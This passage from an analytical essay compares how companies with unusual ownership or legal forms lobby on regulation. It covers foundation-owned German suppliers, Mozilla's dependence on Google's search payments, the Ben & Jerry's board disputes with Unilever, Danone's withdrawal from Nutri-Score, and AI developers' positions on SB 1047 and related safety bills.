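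Continental could have helped distinguish between the two explanations, but its exposure to the rule is disputed and its position on it is unclear. The company spun off its engine business as Vitesco in 2021, which should have reduced its interest in fighting the rule. However, an assessment published by the ACT Initiative, which rates companies' plans for cutting emissions, found that Continental's business model still depended on growth in combustion vehicles. This is surprising because Continental makes so many tyres, which electric cars also need.

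National politics is another possible explanation. In November 2025 the German chancellor asked the Commission to allow new hybrids after 2035, noting that the leaders of all Germany's states had unanimously proposed something similar (Merz, 2025). The three foundation-owned companies are all German, so they may have been following a national consensus, or helping to create it. But Valeo, a French company, wanted the same for hybrids, and InfluenceMap cites 2021 reports that the French government did too.

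A company's products and its ownership are also hard to separate as explanations for its lobbying, because owners influence what it makes. Bosch says its ownership lets it plan for the long term and invest early in new technology. If that led it to build more electric parts than it would have as a listed company, ownership may have softened its lobbying indirectly, and a comparison of companies with similar products would miss the effect. An ACT Initiative assessment found that emissions from Bosch's supply chain and the use of its products fell by 27 percent between 2018 and 2023. It attributed the fall largely to changes in Bosch's products and to the car market's shift to electric vehicles, but it could not show what a listed Bosch would have done.

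Foundation ownership might also make companies fight regulation harder. A listed supplier can sell new shares to pay for new factories, but a foundation that wants to keep control cannot easily let its company do so, and the money must come from profits or debt. Bosch's *Strategie 2030* (2026) reports an operating margin of only 2.0 percent on sales of €91.0 billion in 2025, or about €1.8 billion in operating profit. Managers charged with keeping such a company financially independent could see a rapid end to combustion engines as a threat to that independence.

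### Mozilla and Google's search payments

Mozilla's owner, unlike the German foundations, has a purpose directly related to the rules in question. The Mozilla Foundation is a US nonprofit that aims to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone. It owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Google provides most of the company's revenue by paying to be Firefox's default search engine.

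Mozilla has generally asked for stricter rules on privacy and competition. It has called for a US federal privacy law. In 2022 it supported the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest technology platforms from favouring their own products. Google opposed the bill. Mozilla also backed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires some large platforms to offer users a choice of browser.

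These positions fit the foundation's mission, but they also suit Mozilla's business. Firefox already blocks many of the trackers that advertisers use, so a privacy law would cost Mozilla less than it would cost a company that depends on targeted advertising. Giving people a choice of browser can also bring Firefox new users. Still, Mozilla supported a bill that its largest customer was fighting, so it does not let that customer dictate its politics.

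The US government's competition case against Google's search business was not about safety, but it put Mozilla's mission and its income in more direct conflict. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying browser and phone makers to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department then asked the court to ban such payments, among other remedies.

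Mozilla opposed the ban. Its chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85 percent of Firefox's revenue came from Google. Google therefore provided roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue. Muhlheim said that losing this money would force deep cuts. With fewer engineers, Firefox would get worse and lose users, starting a spiral that could put it out of business. He said that switching to another search engine, such as Microsoft's Bing, would not make up the loss.

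Mozilla answers the charge of self-interest by arguing that its survival serves its mission. Firefox runs on Gecko, the only major browser engine not made by Google or Apple. An engine is the software that turns a website's code into the page on the screen, and whoever controls the main engines has great influence over how the web works. If Firefox disappeared, that influence would be concentrated in Google and Apple. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, pointed out that independent browsers accounted for only 1.15 percent of US search queries. Banning payments to them would therefore do little to loosen Google's hold on search, but it could badly damage competition among browsers.

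The 1.15 percent figure is the strongest part of this defence, because it suggests that the court could have exempted small browsers and kept almost all of the ban's effect on search. The argument that Mozilla needs the money to survive is weaker. It would justify opposing any measure that threatened Google's payments to Mozilla, however much the measure helped the open web. Muhlheim conceded under questioning that it would be better not to depend on one customer for so much revenue. OpenAI's dependence on its investors raises a similar problem.

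Apple, a conventional corporation, also opposed a ban on such payments. Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. Apple and Mozilla thus took the same side, despite having very different owners, when both stood to lose money from Google. Apple would have remained highly profitable without the payments, while Mozilla might have closed, so Mozilla had a stronger claim that more than profit depended on the outcome.

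In September 2025 Judge Mehta declined to ban Google's payments, partly because a ban would harm companies that relied on them, but he barred Google from making its deals exclusive. Mozilla never had to decide whether to accept a smaller but viable Firefox in exchange for a more competitive search market. It would have faced that choice if a cap had halved Google's payments and Firefox could have survived on the rest.

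## Ben and Jerry's under Unilever: a board with power over the company's mission

A conventional corporation has owned all of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, since 2000, but a board with no ownership stake has authority over its social mission. The Mozilla Foundation, by contrast, owns the company whose mission it protects. Ben & Jerry's and its parent took opposite sides on at least one issue, the labelling of genetically modified food.

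### The 2000 agreement

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as Cold War military spending and growth hormones in dairy cows. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen almost 50 percent from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever won with an offer of $43.60 a share, a total of $326 million for a company with annual sales of $237 million (Unilever, 2000).

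To win, Unilever also accepted unusual limits on its own power, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The subsidiary's board had eleven seats, and Unilever filled only two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of the nine asked it to. The agreement divided authority as follows:

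| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Finance and operations | Unilever |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting members of the board |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a decision that harmed the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

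The mission was "progressive" but also "nonpartisan", with eleven listed priorities, including opposition to genetically modified ingredients. It could evolve only in ways consistent with the company's history. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The board's former members quote him in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief from their lawsuit against Unilever.

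The board could veto some decisions but could not carry out many of its own, because every employee reported, directly or indirectly, to a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed. The agreement also left room for dispute over decisions that were both social and operational, such as where to sell ice cream.

### Vermont's labelling law

In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring food made with genetically modified ingredients to be labelled from July 2016. The law did not declare such food unsafe.

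Ben & Jerry's campaigned for Vermont's labelling law. Greenfield spoke publicly in favour of labelling, and the company renamed a brownie flavour "Food Fight!" to raise money for the state's legal defence. Unilever, however, had given more than $400,000 in 2012 to the campaign that defeated a labelling measure on the California ballot. It also belonged to the Grocery Manufacturers Association, which joined three other trade groups in suing to overturn Vermont's law. Unilever's dues supported the association while its subsidiary raised money to defend the law, but membership alone doesn't prove that Unilever wanted the lawsuit.

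The association also lobbied for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress passed such a law in July 2016, setting a national disclosure rule that let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package.

Commercial exposure can explain both positions. Ben & Jerry's was already removing genetically modified ingredients from its ice cream, so the law would cost it little and would draw attention to rivals that still used them. Unilever also sold Hellmann's mayonnaise, which is largely soybean oil, and most American soybeans are genetically modified. Unilever would have had to label such products or change their recipes. Ben & Jerry's was in much the same position as Alder, the fictional heater maker, when most of Alder's heaters already had the switch.

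Legal form may still have mattered earlier. The former directors say in their brief that the board adopted the standards that kept genetically modified ingredients out of the ice cream. If so, the board's authority led to the new recipes, which left the company with little to lose by supporting the law. However, the founders had opposed growth hormones in milk before Unilever bought the company, so it might have done the same without a special board.

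The board had no such influence over Unilever, because it had only the powers that the agreement expressly gave it, and these concerned Ben & Jerry's itself. Unilever remained free to choose its own trade associations and campaign donations, and could pay for them partly out of Ben & Jerry's profits. A board that protects a subsidiary's mission may therefore change what the subsidiary says about a rule without changing the direction of most of the group's lobbying.

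### Sales in Israeli-controlled territory

For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disputes in private, though the independent directors at times considered suing. When the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, the board objected and, by its account, Unilever gave way. Ben and Jerry's also released flavours that supported political causes, including action on climate change.

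The board and Unilever split publicly over Israel. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. Avi Zinger, who held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel, kept selling it in the settlements. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The Unilever-appointed chief executive added a line to the statement saying that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted the line and publicly disowned it.

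More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, whose two appointees voted against the suit, according to Fortune (2022). A judge refused to block the deal that August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported. In a separate suit by Unilever stockholders, another judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether any boycott took place, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. On that reading, the board could declare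 that the sales violated the mission but needed Unilever to stop them.

The board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or supporting them in other ways.

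### The loss of the independent directors

The settlement lasted less than two years. In November 2024 the board sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked its statements on the war in Gaza, including a call for a ceasefire. Fortune (2024) reported that the board also accused Unilever of not staying neutral on other conflicts, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The board later said that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben and Jerry's. An arbitrator had already ruled for Unilever in a related dispute, finding that it had acted reasonably in refusing to fund two groups Mittal had chosen.

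These disputes were about political speech, not safety rules, but they still bear on lobbying. A company that needs its parent's approval to issue a statement will also struggle to campaign publicly for a rule its parent opposes.

Chief executive David Stever left in 2025. The former directors say Unilever pushed him out for cooperating with the board. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Greenfield quit that September, saying the company had lost the independence promised in the sale. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) links his departure to the dispute over Stever.

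In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. At about the same time, new bylaws imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the board's eight members had left, and the two who remained were linked to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

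The former directors argue that the bylaws broke the promise that only a majority of independent directors could ask for a removal. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in their lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that, by its plain meaning, the agreement did not let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules for the board and pursue missed payments under the 2022 settlement. The promises made in 2000 may therefore be binding but leave the board with little power to enforce them.

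Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. A spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper. The new directors have backgrounds in social justice, civil rights and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), so they may not be docile. But their predecessors did not choose them, and the board's independence had rested on directors choosing their own successors.

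The Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026) says it received about $5 million a year from the company until Unilever cut it off in 2025, and that it plans to suspend operations on December 31, 2026, unless it wins in court. Unilever had said the trustees were resisting basic oversight. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal, the former Ben & Jerry's chair, of fostering a toxic culture. Mittal had already sued Unilever for defamation in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

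Ben & Jerry's still comments publicly on politics. Its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, published a commentary on democracy before the 2026 midterm elections, and its sales grew 9 percent in the first three quarters of the year, according to Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026). Cohen, who has no formal role, says Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump, while Magnum calls it a "bold voice for social justice" (*Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, The Straits Times, 2026).

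### Whether mission guardians do too much

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press for profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and a goal such as benefiting society is too open-ended for a company to reward them for serving it. Guardians may then impose heavy costs on investors and set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

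Ben & Jerry's is Fried and Reiter's main example. Its directors wanted to end certain sales, but they provoked Unilever into replacing a licence that was about to expire with permanent rights. The second example is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic less exposed to this problem because a supermajority of its stockholders can end the trust that elects most of its board. They expect guardians who can lose their positions to be more careful, but accept that such guardians are also more likely to do too little.

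The sample consists of those three companies, only two of which had guardians whom investors could not remove. It excludes Bosch and Mozilla because they have no comparable outside investors, and the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because their guardians' missions fit investors' interests. The exclusions are reasonable, but two cases are too few to show how often such guardians fail.

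The evidence of harm to investors is also weaker than it first appears. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but note that it released disappointing financial results around the same time. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, and its shares fell by as much as 6 percent after the results, or about $9 billion. An article they cite attributed that fall to rising commodity costs. Gioino gives a larger loss, of more than a fifth over six months, but that period includes Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. The states sold almost $1 billion in holdings, less than 1 percent of the company's value. The boycott brought Unilever lawsuits and political trouble, but its effect on the share price is unknown.

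Whether the mission was harmed depends on the period and on what counts as the mission. On sales in Israel, the directors got nearly the opposite of what they wanted, although Zinger did not receive the English-language trademarks. The settlement also included money for Palestinian farmers, which Fried and Reiter count as a cost to Unilever but the directors would count as progress. In the twenty years before that, the board apparently helped keep a factory open and changed the company's ingredients, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the arrangement worked well enough in that period.

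A more basic problem is that these guardians seldom managed to override their investor. Unilever reversed their most important decision within a year, and Magnum changed the rules that kept them in office. Fried and Reiter reply that the term limits are legally disputed, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if the directors were unaccountable. That is fair, but Judge Castel's later ruling seems to weaken their position. Ben & Jerry's may be a case of guardians who had enough power to challenge their investor but not enough to prevail.

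Some investors think removing the directors who protect the mission is the greater danger. Fortune (2026) reports that at Magnum's 2026 annual meeting, the investment firm NorthStar complained that the company had dismantled the social mission, which NorthStar considers the source of the brand's value. The 9 percent growth in sales suggests that customers have not yet reacted, though a brand can take years to lose its reputation.

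### Strengthening the parent's duties

Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic and let investors remove their guardians. Other legal scholars instead propose placing more obligations on the parent. Under one proposal, a company like Ben & Jerry's would become a benefit corporation with an independent board, and its parent would owe it a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty) to help it pursue its social mission. Advocates argue that contracts alone are too rigid for a mission that changes over time and too expensive to enforce.

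This plan needs the new duty because only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty in a Delaware public benefit corporation, and a wholly owned subsidiary's only stockholder is its parent. Without a further duty, only Unilever could have sued over its own interference. The subsidiary's board would also need an explicit right to sue, since the former Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case for lack of one.

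Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, has less confidence in fiduciary duties and more in control. She found that the independent board had been "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission, and more effective than Unilever's contractual promises. But she published this before Magnum's bylaws left the board with no independent directors. Her broader conclusion that founders who give up ownership and control have little means of defending a mission has held up better.

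A duty on Unilever to actively help Ben & Jerry's with its mission could also have changed the Vermont labelling fight. Ben & Jerry's board could have objected to Unilever's membership of an association that was suing to overturn the law. Unilever could have answered that it also had duties to its own stockholders, who stood to lose if mayonnaise needed a label. Courts would have had to decide how much a parent must sacrifice for a subsidiary's cause, and a buyer who foresaw that might have offered less than $326 million or insisted on an ordinary board.

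## Danone and the Nutri-Score health label

In June 2020 Danone, which makes yoghurt, plant-based drinks and bottled water, became the first listed company to adopt a French legal status under which a company writes a mission into its articles and a committee monitors that mission but cannot overrule anyone. This is a milder arrangement than the one at Ben & Jerry's, where a separate board could block some decisions by the parent's managers. Danone's stated mission is to bring health through food to as many people as possible. Four years later it began removing Nutri-Score, a voluntary, government-backed nutrition label, from its yoghurt drinks after a new scoring method lowered their grades. Nutri-Score concerns diet, not safety in the narrow sense.

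### What a mission company must do

France created the *société à mission*, or mission company, in 2019. Like a Delaware public benefit corporation, it is a for-profit company with extra terms in its founding documents. It must state a purpose there, along with social and environmental objectives. Danone has four objectives, and the first includes selling healthier products through brands that encourage better nutritional choices.

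A mission committee monitors progress and reports to stockholders every year. It may make any check it thinks appropriate, and the company must give it the documents it needs, according to the English version of the statute published by French Business Law. Most members of Danone's committee are outside experts, but it also includes an employee and a member of Danone's board. An independent body must separately verify, at least every two years, that the company is carrying out its objectives.

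If the company breaks one of the conditions, or the independent body finds that it is not meeting an objective, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can go to court. According to French Business Law's *Article L210-11*, the judge can then order the company to stop calling itself a *société à mission*, with a fine if necessary. A consumer group might therefore be able to sue, whereas in Delaware only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. But the company would lose only the title, because the article doesn't let the judge reverse a business decision or remove a director.

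### How Nutri-Score grades a yoghurt drink

France launched Nutri-Score in 2017 and now governs it with Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. The label goes on the front of a package and runs from a dark green A to a red E. In France, about 1,500 brands with roughly 60 percent of the market use it, according to *Nutri-Score : une voix a suffi pour bloquer la santé publique* (Oberlé, 2026), a blog post that campaigns for the label.

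The score is based on 100 grams of a food or 100 millilitres of a drink. A product gets unfavourable points for energy, sugars, saturated fat and salt, and favourable points for protein, fibre, and fruit, vegetables and legumes. Each unfavourable component can earn up to 20 points and each favourable one up to 7, according to *How does the updated Nutri-Score discriminate and classify the nutritional quality*. The total is the unfavourable points minus the favourable points, and a lower total earns a better grade. Drinks have their own scale, which also penalises sweeteners.

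Milk and yoghurt drinks used to count as general foods. In March 2023 the seven countries adopted a revision that moved them to the stricter beverage scale. In an invented example, a sweet yoghurt drink rated as a food gets 3 unfavourable points and 1 favourable point, and its total of 2 earns a B. Rated as a beverage, the same drink gets 15 unfavourable points and 6 favourable ones, and its total of 9 earns a D.

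Danone's Actimel, a small bottled yoghurt drink, fell by about that much, according to The Connexion's *Danone drops Nutri-Score label on drinkable yoghurts after downgrade*. Other products changed as follows:

| Product | Old grade | Revised grade |
|---|---|---|
| Actimel | A or B | D |
| Danone fruit yoghurt, drinkable | B | D |
| Danone fruit yoghurt, spoonable | B | C |
| HiPro protein yoghurt, drinkable | A | C |
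| HiPro protein yoghurt, spoonable | A | A |
| Skimmed and semi-skimmed milk | A | B |
| Whole milk | B | C |

### Danone's support and its withdrawal

Danone was one of the first food companies to adopt the Nutri-Score label in 2017 (Van Rompaey, 2024, *Why Danone says goodbye to the Nutri-Score*). It also joined calls for the EU to make the label mandatory (Green Queen, *‘Major Inconsistency’: Danone Removes Nutri-Score Label from Dairy & Plant-Based Milk Packaging*). Danone adopted the label three years before it took mission status, so that status cannot explain the decision. The label suited Danone's products. Water gets an A, and Actimel had an A or a B, so a mandatory label would have hurt makers of chocolate and soft drinks far more than Danone.

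In September 2024 Danone announced that it would phase out the Nutri-Score label on all its drinkable dairy and plant-based products. A spokesperson told the consumer group foodwatch (2024) that the decision applied across Europe. The announcement covered only drinks, although some trade publications later wrote that Danone had left the scheme altogether.

Danone acted in France before it had to show the lower grades. Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had applied the new method since January 2024, but the French government did not sign its order until March 14, 2025, and then gave companies two years to change their packaging. In a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government blamed the delay on political upheaval. Two days before the signing, the consumer association Indecosa had accused the agriculture minister of blocking the revision with arguments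 from dairy lobbies, and named Danone among them (*Blocage du Nutri-Score*, 2025). The accusation comes from a campaigner and doesn't show what Danone had asked the minister to do.

Danone had publicly promised that by 2025, 95 percent of its dairy, plant-based and flavoured water drinks by volume would come with "interpretative" nutrition information, meaning a rating and not just a table of numbers. The share was 40.5 percent in 2021, according to the Global Nutrition Report. Danone (2026) reports that it reached 96 percent in 2025, despite the withdrawal. The target counts ratings that appear only online and accepts systems other than Nutri-Score, so Danone could remove a Nutri-Score D from a bottle, publish a different rating on a website and still count the product.

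### The dispute over liquid yoghurt

Danone objects to Nutri-Score's reclassification of drinkable dairy and plant-based products as beverages, not to grading food. It argues that the new category, which also contains soft drinks, gives a false picture of these products' nutritional quality, according to FoodNavigator's *Danone removes Nutri Score* (2024). It also complains that the grades are inconsistent, since a shopper would see an A on a pot of HiPro and a C on a bottle of it.

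Serge Hercberg, the nutrition researcher who created Nutri-Score, defends giving liquid and solid yoghurt different grades. He told Food Ingredients First that people consume them differently, and that the label's scientific committee had concluded that they do not have the same potential health benefits. He pointed out that Danone's fruit yoghurts contain only 6 percent fruit and 10 to 13 grams of sugar per 100 grams. He has also argued that the revision penalises sweetened drinks, not yoghurt drinks in general. Yoghurt drinks with less than 4 percent added sugar can still get a B, according to Food Labelling Services.

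Hercberg seems to be right about sugar. *The Nutritional Profile of Spanish Beverages* found that the revision regraded milkshakes according to how much sugar they contained. The new category also caused only part of the fall Danone complains about. The spoonable fruit yoghurt dropped from B to C without changing category, so the drinkable one would probably have dropped to C as well. Moving to the beverage scale lowered it by one more grade.

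Danone has a better case on HiPro. The spoonable version kept its A, so if the recipes are similar, the drink fell two grades entirely because it was scored on the beverage scale. Plain milk also lost a grade despite having no added sugar, partly because water is the only drink that can get an A under the revision. Reasonable experts could disagree about where yoghurt drinks belong. Danone could still have kept the label while arguing for a different category, which would have let customers see the lower grades.

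### What other food companies did

Many conventional corporations reacted as Danone did. FoodBev reports that Foodwatch identified 33 manufacturers in Germany that had registered for Nutri-Score and then dropped it from some or all of their products. They included PepsiCo, whose Pepsi Zero would have fallen from B to C because of the penalty for sweeteners. According to Oberlé, Kellogg's and the organic brand Bjorg also removed the label from some products. Foodwatch campaigns for a mandatory label, so it has an interest in showing that the voluntary one is failing, but these withdrawals are easy to check in shops.

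Nestlé, also a conventional corporation, has been somewhat steadier in its use of the label. Harvey (2026), in *Lactalis' challenge to Nutri-Score to go before top EU court*, reports that Nestlé said in 2025 it would start removing the label from certain products in Switzerland, where fewer companies were using it, but would keep it elsewhere in Europe. Nestlé sells a wide range of foods, so the new treatment of dairy drinks presumably affected less of its business.

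Ferrero, Mars, Coca-Cola and Lactalis still refuse to use the label. The first three are best known for chocolate and soft drinks, which score badly on sugar. Lactalis, a privately owned French dairy group, sells a lot of cheese, which tends to score badly on saturated fat and salt.

Lactalis is the closest match to Danone, because both sell dairy drinks and both object to the new category. Danone took the label off its bottles, while Lactalis asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the order adopting the new method. Lactalis argues that EU law, not national law, governs nutrition information, and its spokesperson called this the key point of the case.

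Danone is publicly more supportive of labelling. In a September 2026 report under an EU code of conduct for food companies, it says it still supports a "harmonized, interpretative" EU label and calls on policymakers to develop one. Its mission status may have helped sustain that position, but so may its products, since it sells more water than Lactalis and less cheese, which tends to score poorly.

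The request is also weaker than Danone's earlier one because it doesn't name Nutri-Score, ask for a mandatory label or accept any scoring method. The European Commission promised a single mandatory label by the end of 2022 but still hasn't chosen one. Oberlé attributes the delay to pressure from food lobbies and the Italian government. Until the Commission publishes a proposal, a company can support an EU label in principle while hoping for a method that grades its products generously. Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, campaigned for a particular law in Vermont.

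B Lab's new lobbying disclosure rules may provide more evidence, since Danone says the B Corp-certified parts of the company employ 98 percent of its staff.

### The mission committee and Emmanuel Faber

Danone's mission committee had good reason to question the withdrawal, since one of the company's objectives is for its brands to encourage better nutritional choices. Segrestin, Lévêque and Levillain (2025) found in *Sociétés à mission. Une étude des comités de mission* that French mission committees do more than report on performance. They also ask whether managers' decisions fit the company's objectives and encourage the company to reconsider options it had ruled out.

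Any objection to the withdrawal should appear in the committee's report on 2024, which Danone published in April 2025. But the committee could only advise, so even a strong objection would not have restored the label. The outside verifier is also unlikely to have forced Danone to reconsider, because it compares the company's conduct with objectives that the company wrote itself, and Danone could answer that almost all its volume carried nutrition ratings somewhere.

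Danone's removal of its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who had championed mission status, might explain the change. The board dismissed him in March 2021, nine months after stockholders approved the status, following complaints from activist investors about the company's weak performance. His departure shows that mission status does not protect an executive whom investors want to replace.

Faber's departure is much weaker evidence about Nutri-Score. When he left, the countries that run the label had not yet adopted the new rules for beverages, and Danone announced its withdrawal from the label three and a half years later. A successor under pressure to raise profits may have been less willing than Faber to put a D on Actimel. But Faber supported the label when it gave Danone's drinks good grades, and he never had to decide whether to keep it after those grades fell.

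### The fight over a mandatory label

French legislators have twice come close to making Nutri-Score mandatory. According to ExpectPatient's *Ont-ils voté ce qu'ils ont dit ?*, the National Assembly rejected the idea by 120 votes to 117 on December 3, 2025, and by 63 to 62 on October 22, 2026. RTL's *Le Nutri-Score bientôt imposé sur tous les produits ?* (2026) reported that a petition with more than 100,000 signatures had revived the debate that autumn. Low attendance mattered at least as much as opposition in the second vote. Only 28 of the 148 deputies who had signed the amendments took part, and two more votes in favour would have been enough.

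The Lactalis case could threaten even the voluntary label. On June 16, 2026, the Conseil d'État rejected several of the company's arguments but referred two questions to the EU's Court of Justice, Conventus Law reports. The first is whether EU law lets a country recommend a label that combines nutrients into one grade without showing each separately. If it does, the second is whether the grade may also reflect factors such as fruit content and sweeteners. A ruling against France on the first question would undermine the whole design of Nutri-Score, not just its treatment of yoghurt drinks. Foodwatch, by contrast, argued in a legal memorandum that month that member states can already make the label mandatory (foodwatch's *New legal analysis shows* (2026)).

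If France made Nutri-Score mandatory under the current method, bottles of Actimel would have to carry a D. Danone's position on that measure would therefore be better evidence of its priorities than its support for an EU label that nobody has yet designed.

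## AI developers of different legal form on the same safety rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have faced the same series of proposed safety rules since 2024. All six build or sell large general-purpose AI models, so they are easier to compare than Danone and Lactalis, whose product ranges differ a good deal.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust above it for the whole period. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, which capped investors' returns. That company became a PBC in October 2025, still under the nonprofit. Google (part of Alphabet), Microsoft and Meta are conventional corporations. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, began as a benefit corporation and later gave up that status.

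### What each proposal would require

California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to test their models for catastrophic dangers, follow a written safety plan and undergo outside audits if the models cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have let the state go to court before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't set a standard for the plan to meet, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

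The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required a safety plan and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

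Federal preemption would stop states from enforcing some or all of their own AI laws, whether or not a federal standard replaced them. By late November 2026, the main attempts at preemption were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

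### Positions on SB 1047

The California Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the companies sent their main letters that summer. The table gives each company's position, or "unclear" where the public record is inconclusive.

| Company | Form in August 2024 | First position | Amendments sought | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit-controlled | Oppose | None; wanted federal rules instead | Oppose |
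| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | Support only if amended | No new agency, less enforcement before harm, and others | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| Google | Conventional | Oppose unless amended | Some, but details unclear | Unclear after August amendments |
| Microsoft | Conventional | Critical letter to lawmakers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Conventional | "Significant concerns" | Unclear | Unclear after August amendments |
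| xAI | Conventional, formerly a benefit corporation | Musk in favour | None in Musk's post | Musk in favour |

The conventional corporations' objections were fairly similar. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports. Meta had a particular commercial reason to object, because it lets anyone download its Llama models and can't control how people use them. A law that held developers responsible for later misuse would have put Meta at greater legal risk than a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

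Anthropic began as a critic. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written and listed the changes it wanted. Most would have loosened the bill:

- dropping a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division
- letting companies decide what their safety plans contained
- giving them 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents
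- removing contractors from the whistleblower protections
- removing a duty on cloud providers to identify large customers

In return, Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan had contributed to it. It called this deterrence, as opposed to enforcement before any harm. Such a deterrent is weaker the less likely a company thinks a catastrophe is, so the plan would have put the least pressure on the companies that worried least. For a hypothetical developer facing $500 million in liability if its model contributes to a disaster, the expected cost is $5 million a year if its managers put the chance at 1 in 100 a year, which is enough to justify a serious safety effort, but only $50,000 if they put it at 1 in 10,000. Anthropic acknowledged that sceptics could choose, at their own risk, not to guard against dangers they did not believe in.

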